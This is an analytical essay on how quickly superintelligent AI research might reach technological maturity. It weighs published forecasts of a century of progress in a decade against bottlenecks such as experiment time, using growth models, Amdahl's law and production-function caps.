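# How fast could superintelligent research reach technological maturity? The bottlenecks and how to estimate them

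## The question: how long from superintelligent research to mature technology

Technological maturity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the state of a civilization that has nearly all the technological capabilities it could ever attain. AI that does research might bring a civilization to that state far sooner than human researchers would. Some forecasters expect such AI to produce a hundred years of technological progress in ten years or fewer. Sceptics answer that a drug trial, a power station or a copper mine takes years however clever its planners are. Any estimate of the time needed depends on the choice of starting point, end point and unit, and different choices can move the estimate by decades even when people agree on the facts.

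### Maturity and the completion conjecture

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) places technological maturity at the end of a successful transition to machine intelligence, when human labour is obsolete and human nature "becomes entirely malleable". His reason for thinking that a civilization would approach this state is the technological completion conjecture, which he proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that, provided research and development "do not effectively cease", humanity will sooner or later obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

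The proviso matters because a collapse of civilization or a lasting worldwide halt to research would leave the conjecture true but useless. If research continues, Bostrom expects even neglected capabilities to be developed eventually, because better instruments and better general understanding keep reducing the effort each one takes. He also names two ways he could be wrong. Some capability might be physically possible but so hard to develop that even endless effort would never achieve it. Or a capability might depend on one particular technology that nobody ever develops, although research continues elsewhere.

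Taken literally, the conjecture is false, as Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development*. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while matter and time are finite, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. Sandberg finds this objection uninteresting. He cares whether an advanced civilization has the significant capabilities, or could get a missing one if it wanted to. Different devices can also provide the same capability, as relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all do the switching in a computer. An estimate therefore needs the date of the first workable route to a capability, and a dead end on one route may cause little delay.

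The conjecture doesn't include a date. Bostrom's argument is about the long run, and an article on *Deep Utopia* in The Independent put maturity "years or millennia away".

### Where the clock starts

The starting point is the arrival of superintelligent research, whose date is a separate forecast. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes artificial superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organizations of humans. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms, which are summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on its third chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do at all. Superintelligent research here combines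 all three, with a great many copies running fast, each better than the best human scientists.

It seems fairly clear that a superintelligence would think faster than humans, but it is hard to say how much faster. The same post repeats Bostrom's figure that electronic components can be ten million times faster than neurons, but a mind built from them would not necessarily think faster by the same factor. To a mind running at a thousand times human speed, a three-year experiment would feel like three thousand years.

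The usual measure of this thinking is research effort, the total that people and AI together put into research, counted in equivalent human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, define the AI share as the number of *remote* human researchers who could make the same contribution. A remote researcher can read, calculate and give instructions but cannot pick up a pipette. The measure is also rough for the most capable minds. Pollock's notes on *Superintelligence* quote a passage in which Bostrom suggests that a loose crowd of lesser minds could not solve some problems piece by piece, because the problems have too many interlocking parts and no steps that anyone could check separately. If so, no number of ordinary researchers would be equivalent to a mind that could solve them.

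Nearly all the early AI results that Genewein and colleagues list came from work done entirely on a computer. They include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, and a 500,000-line program that AI translated from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The clearest exception is a search for new uses of existing drugs, which somebody still has to test. Superintelligent research would start with the laboratories, mines and factories that people have already built.

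### Four finishing lines

"When will we have it?" has at least four reasonable answers.

1. When someone knows that the thing is possible. Physicists and engineers can often settle this on paper. Bostrom borrows from Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, the name "theoretical applied science" for the study of systems that nobody can yet build, by simulation and by derivation from known laws.
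2. When there is a tested design, meaning a plan together with measurements showing that the parts work as the plan requires.
3. When one example is doing the real job under real conditions.
4. When the technology is in wide use.

Nuclear power shows how far apart these can lie.

| Finishing line | Event | Year | Years since the previous line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be possible | After the splitting of uranium, physicists see that a chain reaction could release energy | 1939 | |
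| Tested design | The experimental reactor EBR-I in Idaho generates electricity | 1951 | 12 |
| One working example | Calder Hall in England feeds a public grid on a commercial scale | 1956 | 5 |
| Wide use | Reactors supply about 15% of the world's electricity | mid-1980s | about 30 |

The placement of these lines is debatable. Enrico Fermi's team ran a chain reaction in Chicago in 1942, and a small Soviet plant at Obninsk sent power to a grid in 1954. Moving the lines changes how the years are divided among the steps, but the total stays at about 45 years, and the last step took well over half of that. If an author means the second line and a reader means the fourth, they will differ by more than thirty years on this one technology.

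These intervals depend partly on funding and interest. The same discovery led to a bomb in about six and a half years because a government at war paid for speed. Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, which Sandberg mentions, took far longer. Babbage conceived it in the 1820s and most of it had been built by 1991, although the workshops of his own day could probably have made the parts accurately enough. Past delays combine slow thinking, lack of money, indifference and clock time, which is the time a physical process takes regardless of how much thought goes into it. Superintelligent research removes the delay from slow thinking and may reduce the delays from lack of money and indifference. Historical intervals are therefore a poor guide until somebody has separated out the clock time in them.

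Bostrom's definition of maturity doesn't require the fourth line, since he notes that obtaining a capability does not imply using it. Sandberg's wording is looser still. A civilization with a tested design for a fusion plant, but thirty years of construction ahead of it, arguably already has "the ability to achieve" fusion power. The stricter reading, which requires at least one working example, is safer for an estimate because designs often fail when they are built. Anyone who wants to know when the technology will change people's lives needs the fourth line as well.

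### Latency and throughput

Research can improve in latency, the time one project takes from start to finish, or in throughput, the number of projects finished per year. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster or by baking more cakes.

Suppose that a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four spent on analysis, design and planning and six on testing in animals and patients. Twenty teams with staggered starts finish two drugs a year. If AI supplied ten times as many teams, with laboratories and patients to match, the field would finish twenty drugs a year, but only after ten years, because each drug would still take as long as before. If the AI also thought a hundred times faster than people, the four years would shrink to about two weeks, and a drug would take six years and two weeks. Thinking a million times faster would save only about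 two more weeks, because testing would still take six years.

Throughput can still save time where people would otherwise have made their attempts one after another. Suppose each six-year attempt has a one in ten chance of working. A single team needs ten attempts on average, or sixty years. Fifty teams starting together have a better than 99% chance that at least one succeeds within the first six years. This assumes that the attempts fail independently. If all fifty rest on the same mistaken idea about the disease, they fail together, and the next round begins in year seven.

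Having many researchers therefore helps most when a problem can be approached in many separate ways, and least when everyone has to wait for a single slow process.

### What "a century of progress" measures

Most published estimates give a speed, such as a century's worth of progress in a certain number of years, rather than a date for maturity. There is no agreed unit for this speed, and three are in use.

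Economists would measure technological progress by productivity, the output an economy gets from given inputs. Over a century, productivity multiplies by 2.7 if it grows 1% a year and by 7.2 if it grows 2%. Achieving the same gain in ten years takes annual growth of about 10% or 22%, respectively, so even with this measure the target depends on which past rate one takes as normal. Productivity statistics also miss much of what people want from technology, such as longer lives.

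Another approach is to list inventions. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine everything from 1925 to 2025, including penicillin, the atomic bomb, the structure of DNA, computers and the internet, happening within one decade. The exercise is vivid, but inventions are hard to count. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* reports that in four different lists of significant advances, the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists grew. Each list would then have about the same number of advances for every period. This is a forum comment, and other readers asked to see the data. But one reply plausibly suggests that people judge significance by the standards of the period and pick only the top advances, however many others there were. If so, a list might not show a real tenfold acceleration.

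Performance curves are precise and follow one measurable quantity, but they eventually reach limits. The number of transistors on a chip grew a millionfold in about forty years, doubling every two years. A century at that rate would bring fifty doublings, and fitting them into a decade would require one about every ten weeks. The price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures. Another hundred years at that pace would make panels about 50,000 times cheaper, which is impossible because a panel can't cost less than its glass.

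The answer can depend on how progress is measured. Suppose that over ten years AI transforms mathematics, software and office work while medicine and energy stand still. Measured by productivity, that decade might count as a century of progress. Measured by a list of advances, the result would depend on what the list included, and measured by life expectancy, there would be no progress. MacAskill told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that an accelerated century would not contain the same advances as an ordinary one, and that people might still not know what a good diet is at the end of it, since the ideal trial would take seventy years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates its century of progress with a list of advances but calculates it with a model from growth economics, so the illustration and the estimate measure slightly different things.

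None of the three units measures the distance to maturity. Nobody knows how many centuries of progress at the old rate remain. Maturity also depends on the slowest of the important technologies, not on average progress.

### Five limits and two examples

Five kinds of limit could slow research even when it has all the intelligence it can use. Experiments and tests take as long as the process they study, such as ageing or radiation damage to steel. Some steps cannot begin until others have ended, as the telescope had to wait for clear glass. Factories, chip plants and power stations take time to get working after someone decides to build them. Mines, energy supply and the stock of machines have to grow from their starting size. Finally, regulators need time to permit the result, and households need time to accept and buy it.

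Two technologies will serve as test cases because the limits affect them so differently. The first is a drug that slows human ageing. Mammals age at widely different rates, so slower ageing is physically possible, but we don't know whether a drug can cause it in adult humans. Genewein and colleagues caution that even a superintelligence might not be able to "cure" ageing. Such a drug might be cheap to manufacture, but testing it would mean following people as they age or finding an early measurement that regulators will accept instead. The third finishing line for this technology is an approved drug that demonstrably slows ageing in patients, and the fourth is routine use by older people.

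The second is fusion power, electricity from joining light atomic nuclei. Physicists have produced fusion reactions in the laboratory for decades, so its possibility is not in doubt. The difficulty is designing a machine that produces more electricity than it consumes and withstands its own radiation for years. Building power stations would then take a great deal of steel, concrete and specialized equipment. The third line is one station supplying a grid, and the fourth is enough stations to provide a substantial share of the world's electricity.

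## Published estimates of a century of progress in a decade, and what they assume

Most forecasts of a century of progress in a decade come from people who run AI companies. The best known is about biology, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, raised the possibility of a larger speed-up in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, talked about the end of disease on *60 Minutes* in 2025. The fullest calculation is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which covers technology as a whole.

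Two well-known works on the other side are *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, and *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

| Who | Field | Claim | Start of the clock | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Biology and medicine | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 | AI that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields | Rate of major discoveries |
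| MacAskill and Moorhouse | All technology | 100 years in less than 10, more likely than not | Soon after AI matches the thinking of all human researchers | Model from growth economics |
| Altman | Research in general | Perhaps a decade of research in a year or a month | Not stated | None: a conditional remark |
| Hassabis | Medicine | The end of disease, perhaps within a decade or so | 2025 | Faster drug design |
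| Acemoglu | US productivity | At most 0.66% extra over ten years | 2024 | Share of tasks that AI can do profitably |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Economy and society | Change over decades, with no figure for research | Not stated | Slow spread of earlier technologies |

### Amodei's argument from major discoveries

Amodei assumes what he calls powerful AI, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It would have no body, but it could order materials, control laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to run. He imagines it as a virtual biologist that does the whole job, which is a much stronger assumption than that AI will improve data analysis.

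By his count, biology gets about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique that many other researchers then use. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks these few discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field, and that enough talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. At ten times the old pace, five to ten years would bring fifty to a hundred years of progress.

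The factor of ten is a guess, but Amodei gives reasons for it. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches. Many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for people to realize that it could edit genes generally. Successful projects were often small ones that nobody thought promising. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work on them at once.

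This is decent evidence that biology has been short of good ideas, but weaker evidence for a tenfold speedup. Missed opportunities are easy to see in hindsight, and some only became valuable once other tools existed. CRISPR, for example, is far more useful to a laboratory that can already read genomes cheaply. The overall speedup also depends on how much progress comes from major discoveries. If they drive half of it, and that half speeds up tenfold while the other half keeps its old pace, total progress is 5.5 times faster and ten years bring 55 years of progress. Amodei believes that everything else in biology mostly follows from the major discoveries, in which case the other half would speed up too. He bases this on his experience of the field and doesn't test it.

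Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can do: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around many of these over time, but not at once. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, yet very sceptical of 100 years in one, because he expects AI to raise throughput far more than it cuts latency. Each project would still need several rounds of experiments. His timetable allows about a year to take a drug from start to finish, which depends on an optimistic view of clinical trials.

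Amodei's list of likely results includes a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, and he extends that trend, though he acknowledges that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths. He adds that some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%. He notes in a footnote that we might double the human lifespan within the five to ten years and not yet know it. His forecast for ageing is therefore closer to a promising drug design than to a drug shown to work, unless researchers find a reliable early measurement of ageing, which he guesses may be the most important missing piece.

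In *The Adolescence of Technology* (early 2026), Amodei widened his claim, writing that we will probably get a "century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade". He also repeated a suggestion that the economy might grow by 10–20% a year. Ten years of such growth would multiply output by between 2.6 and 6.2. An economy growing at 2% a year takes about 48 to 92 years to do the same, so only the top of his range comes close to a century. The essay is mostly about the dangers of AI and contains no new argument for such fast progress. His earlier argument was about biology, and it isn't obvious that a few discoveries would do as much for housing or steel.

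The other two executives gave less detail. Altman said that if AI can do a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month, progress will obviously be very different, but he gave no probability that it can. Hassabis said that AI might help to end disease within the next decade or so, and that he saw no reason why not. His main reason was that AI could cut drug design from years to months or even weeks. That may well be right, but in the earlier example of a drug that takes ten years, it would save at most the four years of analysis, design and planning.

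### How the research-effort model works

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the stock of chips for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together these trends multiply AI research effort by about 25 a year, but the number of human researchers grows by only about 4%. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers do, total research effort would therefore start growing almost as fast as AI research effort.

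The estimate doesn't depend on the present trend continuing. In the conservative case, training runs stop getting bigger at about the time AI reaches parity with humans, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Each year after that, models become 2.5 times as efficient and the stock of chips doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold (10^7) in a decade. In the aggressive case, it grows 25-fold a year, or about 10^14-fold in a decade.

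An equation from growth economics turns this effort into progress:

pace of progress = k × (research effort)^λ × (technology level)^(−β)

The pace is the percentage by which technology improves in a year, and k is a constant that sets the scale. The parallel-effort exponent, λ, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, so doubling the effort makes progress only 68% faster, and a hundredfold increase makes it about thirty times faster.

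The other exponent, β, describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. The notes to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), for the estimate that research effort grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while the pace of progress stayed roughly constant. The notes also take β = 2.4 from their work. With these values, each time technology becomes twice as good, maintaining the same pace takes about nine times as much research.

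In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, technology improves by 1.25% a year if research effort grows 4% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4). Over a hundred years, that multiplies productivity by about 3.5. They define a century of progress in a decade as achieving the same gain within ten years.

The required effort is easiest to calculate with λ = 1. Over an ordinary century, with research effort growing 4% a year, the world would do about 1,300 times as much research as it does in one year today. Doing all of it in ten years takes an average of 130 times today's effort. Since effort starts at today's level, it must end up about 900 times higher. Duplicated work raises the figure further.

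### Checking the 600-fold figure

The figure of 600 comes from a shortcut in the notes. It assumes that research effort immediately jumps by a factor of 21.5, which makes progress ten times faster when λ is 0.75. Effort then grows 40% a year, ten times the usual rate, for ten years to maintain that pace as ideas become harder to find. Multiplying the initial jump by the growth over those ten years gives about 620.

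MacAskill and Moorhouse say the true requirement is slightly higher than a 21.5-fold increase in research effort, since nobody expects effort to jump that much overnight. Their numerical check gives growth of around 100% a year, or about 1,000-fold in a decade. Solving the equation for steady growth gives a higher figure. Effort that doubles every year produces about 80 years of progress in a decade, and a full century requires effort to grow about 2.2-fold a year, or 2,700-fold over the decade. Their conservative case also comes out at about 280 years of progress, not the more than 300 they state.

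Neither difference threatens their conclusion. The conservative case supplies far more effort than a century needs, whatever reasonable value λ has:

| λ | Growth in effort needed for a century in a decade | Progress in ten years if effort grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 900-fold (2.0 times a year) | about 310 years |
| 0.75 | about 2,700-fold (2.2 times a year) | about 280 years |
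| 0.5 | about 27,000-fold (2.8 times a year) | about 220 years |

These figures assume steady growth in effort, a normal rate of 4% a year, and no shortage of laboratories. Changing λ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the required effort by thirty but reduces progress by less than a third. In the aggressive case with λ = 0.75, the model gives about 660 years.

β doesn't appear in the table because it cancels out. Anyone who changes λ has to change β with it, so that 4% growth in effort still reproduces past progress. The ordinary century that serves as the yardstick runs into the same increase in difficulty as the fast one. What matters is how much research effort has had to grow to keep progress steady.

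The evidence for λ is thin. Jones and Williams, whom the notes cite, give some evidence that it is above 0.5. Ekerdt and Wu argue that about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers is actually a fall in average ability, because research took in less able people as it expanded. Copies of an AI would not get worse as their number grew, which suggests a λ closer to 1. But copies of one model might share its blind spots and duplicate one another's work more than people do. All of this evidence comes from a world in which research effort grew about twentyfold in ninety years, and the model extrapolates from it to ten-million-fold growth in ten years.

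### The allowance for experiments and equipment

The equation so far counts only thinking as an input to research, but research also takes laboratories, technicians and waiting. To be "conservative", MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that these other needs raise the required growth in thinking tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000.

A note roughly supports the number. In the note, research effort becomes thinking^0.7 × physical input^0.3, where physical input means hands-on labour and equipment. The 0.7 is the share of research spending that goes to labour, according to the US National Science Foundation. If physical input doesn't grow at all, the first jump in thinking has to be 3.7 times larger than before, and its growth afterwards about 43% faster, to make up the difference.

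Combining these two corrections, which the note doesn't do, raises the 620-fold requirement to about 9,800-fold, close to the 10,000 in the text. If effort grows steadily, without the initial jump, the 2,700-fold requirement rises to about 80,000-fold. Even then, the conservative case produces about 170 years of progress in the decade.

The allowance therefore has a derivation of sorts, but it depends on a Cobb–Douglas function, a formula that MacAskill and Moorhouse chose but did not test. The function fixes the elasticity of substitution at one, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. At a given level of technology, every tenfold increase in thinking would make research more than three times faster, without limit, even if the world's laboratories stayed at their present size. If experiments are harder to replace than the formula assumes, research in those same laboratories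 has a maximum speed that more thinking cannot raise.

The result also depends on the 0.7 share for thinking, which could be too high because wages pay for technicians' manual work as well as scientists' thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no clear reason to lower it, because AI might take over some of what research budgets now count as non-labour costs. With a share of 0.5, the conservative case gives only about 100 years of progress, which is still a century in a decade but leaves no margin if any other assumption is too optimistic.

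Another note, based on a suggestion by the economist Phil Trammell, covers experiments that have to be done in sequence. AI researchers would first take the tasks that many can do at once. As those ran out, they would spend more and more of their time waiting for earlier experiments to finish. In this version, each tenfold increase in effort adds a fixed amount to the pace of progress, whereas in the main equation it multiplies the pace. After a ten-million-fold increase, technology improves by 19.6% a year, about thirteen times a normal rate of 1.5%. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case "no longer seems clear" here, especially since this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The case is weaker than they suggest, because progress reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily, the average over the ten years is about 10.6%, which adds up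 to about 70 years of progress.

The paper's text also misstates the low end of the expected growth in AI research capability over the decade. It gives a range from ten-billion-fold to a hundred-trillion-fold. The higher figure matches the aggressive case in the table of scenarios, but the lower one should be ten million, a thousand times smaller. This leaves a margin of 1,000 over the paper's own requirement of 10,000, where the text implies a million, and a margin of about 120 over the steady-growth requirement of 80,000. The argument still holds with these smaller margins, but it has less room for error.

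Another reason MacAskill and Moorhouse are confident is that a century of progress on average doesn't require every field to speed up. Fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow progress in medicine. But they acknowledge in a note that when a sector becomes much more productive, its share of the economy can shrink, as farming's did. Its later gains then count for less in the total, so the slow fields would come to dominate the average.

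The ten years begin soon after AI reaches parity with human researchers and include a lag of a few years before the extra effort shows up in technology. The current web text is slightly more cautious than the 2025 PDF about when parity will come. The PDF calls parity with the best human researchers fairly likely "within the coming years", which the web text changes to "within the coming decade or two". The web text also adds a warning that larger training runs might bring smaller and smaller improvements. Both versions use the same 600-fold requirement and 300 years.

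### Why the low estimates are so low

Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of tasks it will take over by the average cost savings on those tasks. AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the US economy, and he expects firms to find automation profitable for about 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Using AI cuts the cost of these tasks by about 14% on average, so productivity rises by about 0.66% over the decade. This equals about six months of progress at the 1.25% a year in MacAskill and Moorhouse's baseline.

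The estimates of six months and three centuries are mostly about different things. Acemoglu estimated what the AI of about 2023 would do for existing work. He left out AI that transforms science because he did not expect it to have large effects within the ten years he considered. His figure is a forecast for a decade without superintelligent research, so we can learn little from it about the decade after such research arrives.

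The same goes for *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, by Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite it as a sceptical treatment, but reply that it largely models AI that cannot replace human researchers and that it contains a calculation error.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply more directly, although they give no number for research. They separate inventing AI methods from building useful products and from adoption, and expect each to move at its own pace. Much of their case is about slow adoption, as when factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity. Slow adoption delays wide use more than discovery, but Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more intelligence would speed up learning in areas where knowledge comes only from trying things out in the world.

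Amodei says that the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias, whom he considers careful thinkers, have raised this view, though he doubts that either fully holds it. He answers that he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress. He is probably right, but this only shows that intelligence would help. A sceptic could agree and still expect research to go twice as fast rather than ten times as fast.

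In a later essay, *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that scientists produce vastly more papers than they did a century ago, without a matching increase in progress. They suspect the bottleneck is how a field absorbs and checks new ideas. If so, a large increase in AI-written research might even slow progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's model starts from a similar observation, that research effort has multiplied but progress has not sped up. They attribute this to ideas becoming harder to find, which a large enough increase in effort would overcome. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, more effort of the same kind would achieve little. We can't tell which explanation is right from long-run figures for researchers and productivity, because both predict the observed trends.

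## How much of research can be sped up by thinking faster

Faster thinking shortens some of the work in a research project, such as analysis and design, and leaves other work as it was, such as waiting for cells to grow. Computer engineers have the same problem when they speed up only part of a program. They estimate the effect on the whole with Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

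speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the fraction of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If thinking takes 80% of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the project takes 20% + 8% = 28% of its old time, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time at all, the other 20% would remain, so the project could run at most 5 times as fast.

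| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The first row matches the earlier example of a drug that takes four years of thinking and six of testing. Faster thinking can make a field ten times faster only if everything else now takes 10% of the time or less.

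Amdahl's law treats a project as a fixed list of steps. But a laboratory that could do much more thinking might plan its experiments better and learn more from each one. Economists allow for this with a more general formula.

### Why unlimited thinking can have a limited effect

The constant-elasticity production function combines two inputs into one output:

research output = [α × experiments^ρ + (1 − α) × thinking^ρ]^(1/ρ)

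The weight α is the importance of experiments at the starting point, and ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − ρ), so when ρ is below zero, the elasticity is below one and economists call the inputs complements. Each is then most useful when there is plenty of the other, as with cooks and ovens.

Suppose ρ is −0.2, the weights are equal, and today's amount of each input is 1. Thinking raised to the power −0.2 is 1 divided by its fifth root, so this term shrinks to zero as thinking grows without limit, leaving only the 0.5 from experiments. Raising 0.5 to the power 1/ρ, which is −5, gives 2^5 = 32. An endless supply of perfect researchers would therefore make research at most 32 times faster. In general, the cap is α^(1/ρ), where α is the weight on experiments.

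Tom Davidson discusses this roughly 30-fold cap in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Research speed approaches the cap slowly. A thousand times as much thinking makes research about 10 times faster, and ten million times as much makes it about 26 times faster.

If ρ is −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with α as the share of time that thinking doesn't affect. If ρ is 0, the speedup has no cap, and the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also starts from the Cobb–Douglas case, with an elasticity of one between scientists and computing power.

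The result depends a good deal on that choice. The last column below shows the conservative case from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, recalculated with only ρ changing. The calculation holds laboratories at their present size and keeps the paper's 30% weight on experiments and its other assumptions.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Cap with equal weights | Cap with a 30% weight on experiments | Years of progress in the decade (30% weight) |
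|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | none | about 170 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | about 170,000 | about 115 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | about 410 | about 73 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | about 20 | about 37 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.3 | about 18 |

If laboratories don't grow, making a century of progress in a decade requires ρ to be somewhere above −0.2. They would presumably grow during those ten years, and each cap rises in proportion to the supply of experiments, so the lower rows are pessimistic. Even so, changing ρ, which nobody has measured for science as a whole, can cut the estimate from 170 years of progress to 18.

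### Benjamin Jones's model of a research budget

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress. "Machines" include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The rate of progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The bottleneck parameter, θ, plays the same role as ρ above, applied to a long list of tasks.

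If machines become 1% more productive, progress speeds up by 1% times their share of research spending, which Jones puts at about a third. Large improvements speed up progress by less than this rule suggests, because spending shifts towards whatever the machines can't do.

In his main examples, he assumes that θ is −1, that machines account for a third of spending and, where it matters, that machines do half of the tasks today.

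| Change | Progress becomes faster by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely good at everything they do now | 2.25 |
| AI does half of the present machine work and becomes infinitely good at it | 1.44 |
| Machines take over every human task but get no better | 2.25 |
| Machines take over 25% of human tasks and become infinitely good at all their work | 4 |
| Machines take over 90% of human tasks and become infinitely good at all their work | 225 |

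Amdahl's law would give 1.5 in the first row, since a third of the work disappears. Jones gets 2.25 because the laboratory spends the money it saves on the remaining tasks, which speeds progress by another factor of 1.5. This extra gain is possible when money is the constraint, because the laboratory can hire more people, but a bigger budget doesn't shorten a six-year trial. Jones's figures measure progress per dollar, so the lower Amdahl figure is safer for estimating how long a single project will take.

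The speed-up of 225 in the last row depends on telescopes, centrifuges and every other research machine becoming infinitely productive along with the AI. If half of the machine spending goes on equipment that AI doesn't improve, the same formula gives about 18. If the laboratory also can't use its savings to shorten the remaining work, the speed-up is only about 4.

Jones sensibly concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. With θ at −1, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over roughly half of the tasks that people do now, however intelligent it is. If AI took over 60% of them, machines would have to become about 100 times more productive, and at 80%, ten times. He applies this to Amodei's millions of virtual geniuses, who would not speed up progress tenfold if more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer.

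To estimate how strong the bottlenecks are in practice, Jones relies on a 2019 study that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor published of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that θ was below zero in apparently every field, with a median of about −1. This is the most direct evidence from science itself, but it measures how the abilities of human team members combine, so applying it to people and machines requires a further assumption.

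He also suggests a rough test, which is to check whether progress exploded when some important research task became vastly easier. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that much. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, solved a hard problem in biology without speeding up drug development much overall. These examples show that making one task easier has a limited effect on the whole field, but they are weaker evidence about AI that could do most of the thinking at once.

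Jones discusses several fields but doesn't estimate all three quantities for any of them. He expects superintelligence to speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is cognitive, but perhaps only modestly in drug development and particle physics. For example, AI can help find the mutation behind a cancer and the structure of the protein involved, but developing a drug also requires laboratory measurements and tests in cells, animals and people.

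He comes closest to a measurement in machine learning. PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 research papers, divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system at the time scored 21%. A newer system would probably score higher, but even a perfect score would cover only replication and not the choice of what to study.

### Weak links across the economy

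Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had applied the same idea to economic growth in 2019. In their model, machines take over the tasks of making goods and producing ideas on a fixed schedule. Growth can explode if machines eventually take over all of these tasks, but tasks left to people can hold it back however productive the machines become.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) have since fitted a model of this kind to American data. They treat production as a set of weak links, so that total output can never exceed that of the scarcest task, and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Part of their case is that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, while the share of income paid to computers in the US private business sector fell from 4.3% around 2000 to about 3%. Computing power became so cheap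 that its share of income shrank, as one would expect if it can't easily replace the other things production needs.

Jones and Tonetti's history of automation supports Benjamin Jones's point about the range of tasks. They estimate that 87% of the growth in US business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. To make this estimate, they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks had been automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". They also label the paper preliminary, so the 87% may change.

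In the model's projections, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, which suggests that the model is no longer realistic by then. In both cases, growth speeds up slowly at first. Charles Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that machines have to take over the vast majority of the weak links before growth accelerates.

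### The dispute over computing power

The most detailed argument about ρ concerns AI research during a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. The amount of thinking would multiply, but the computing power for experiments would stay the same.

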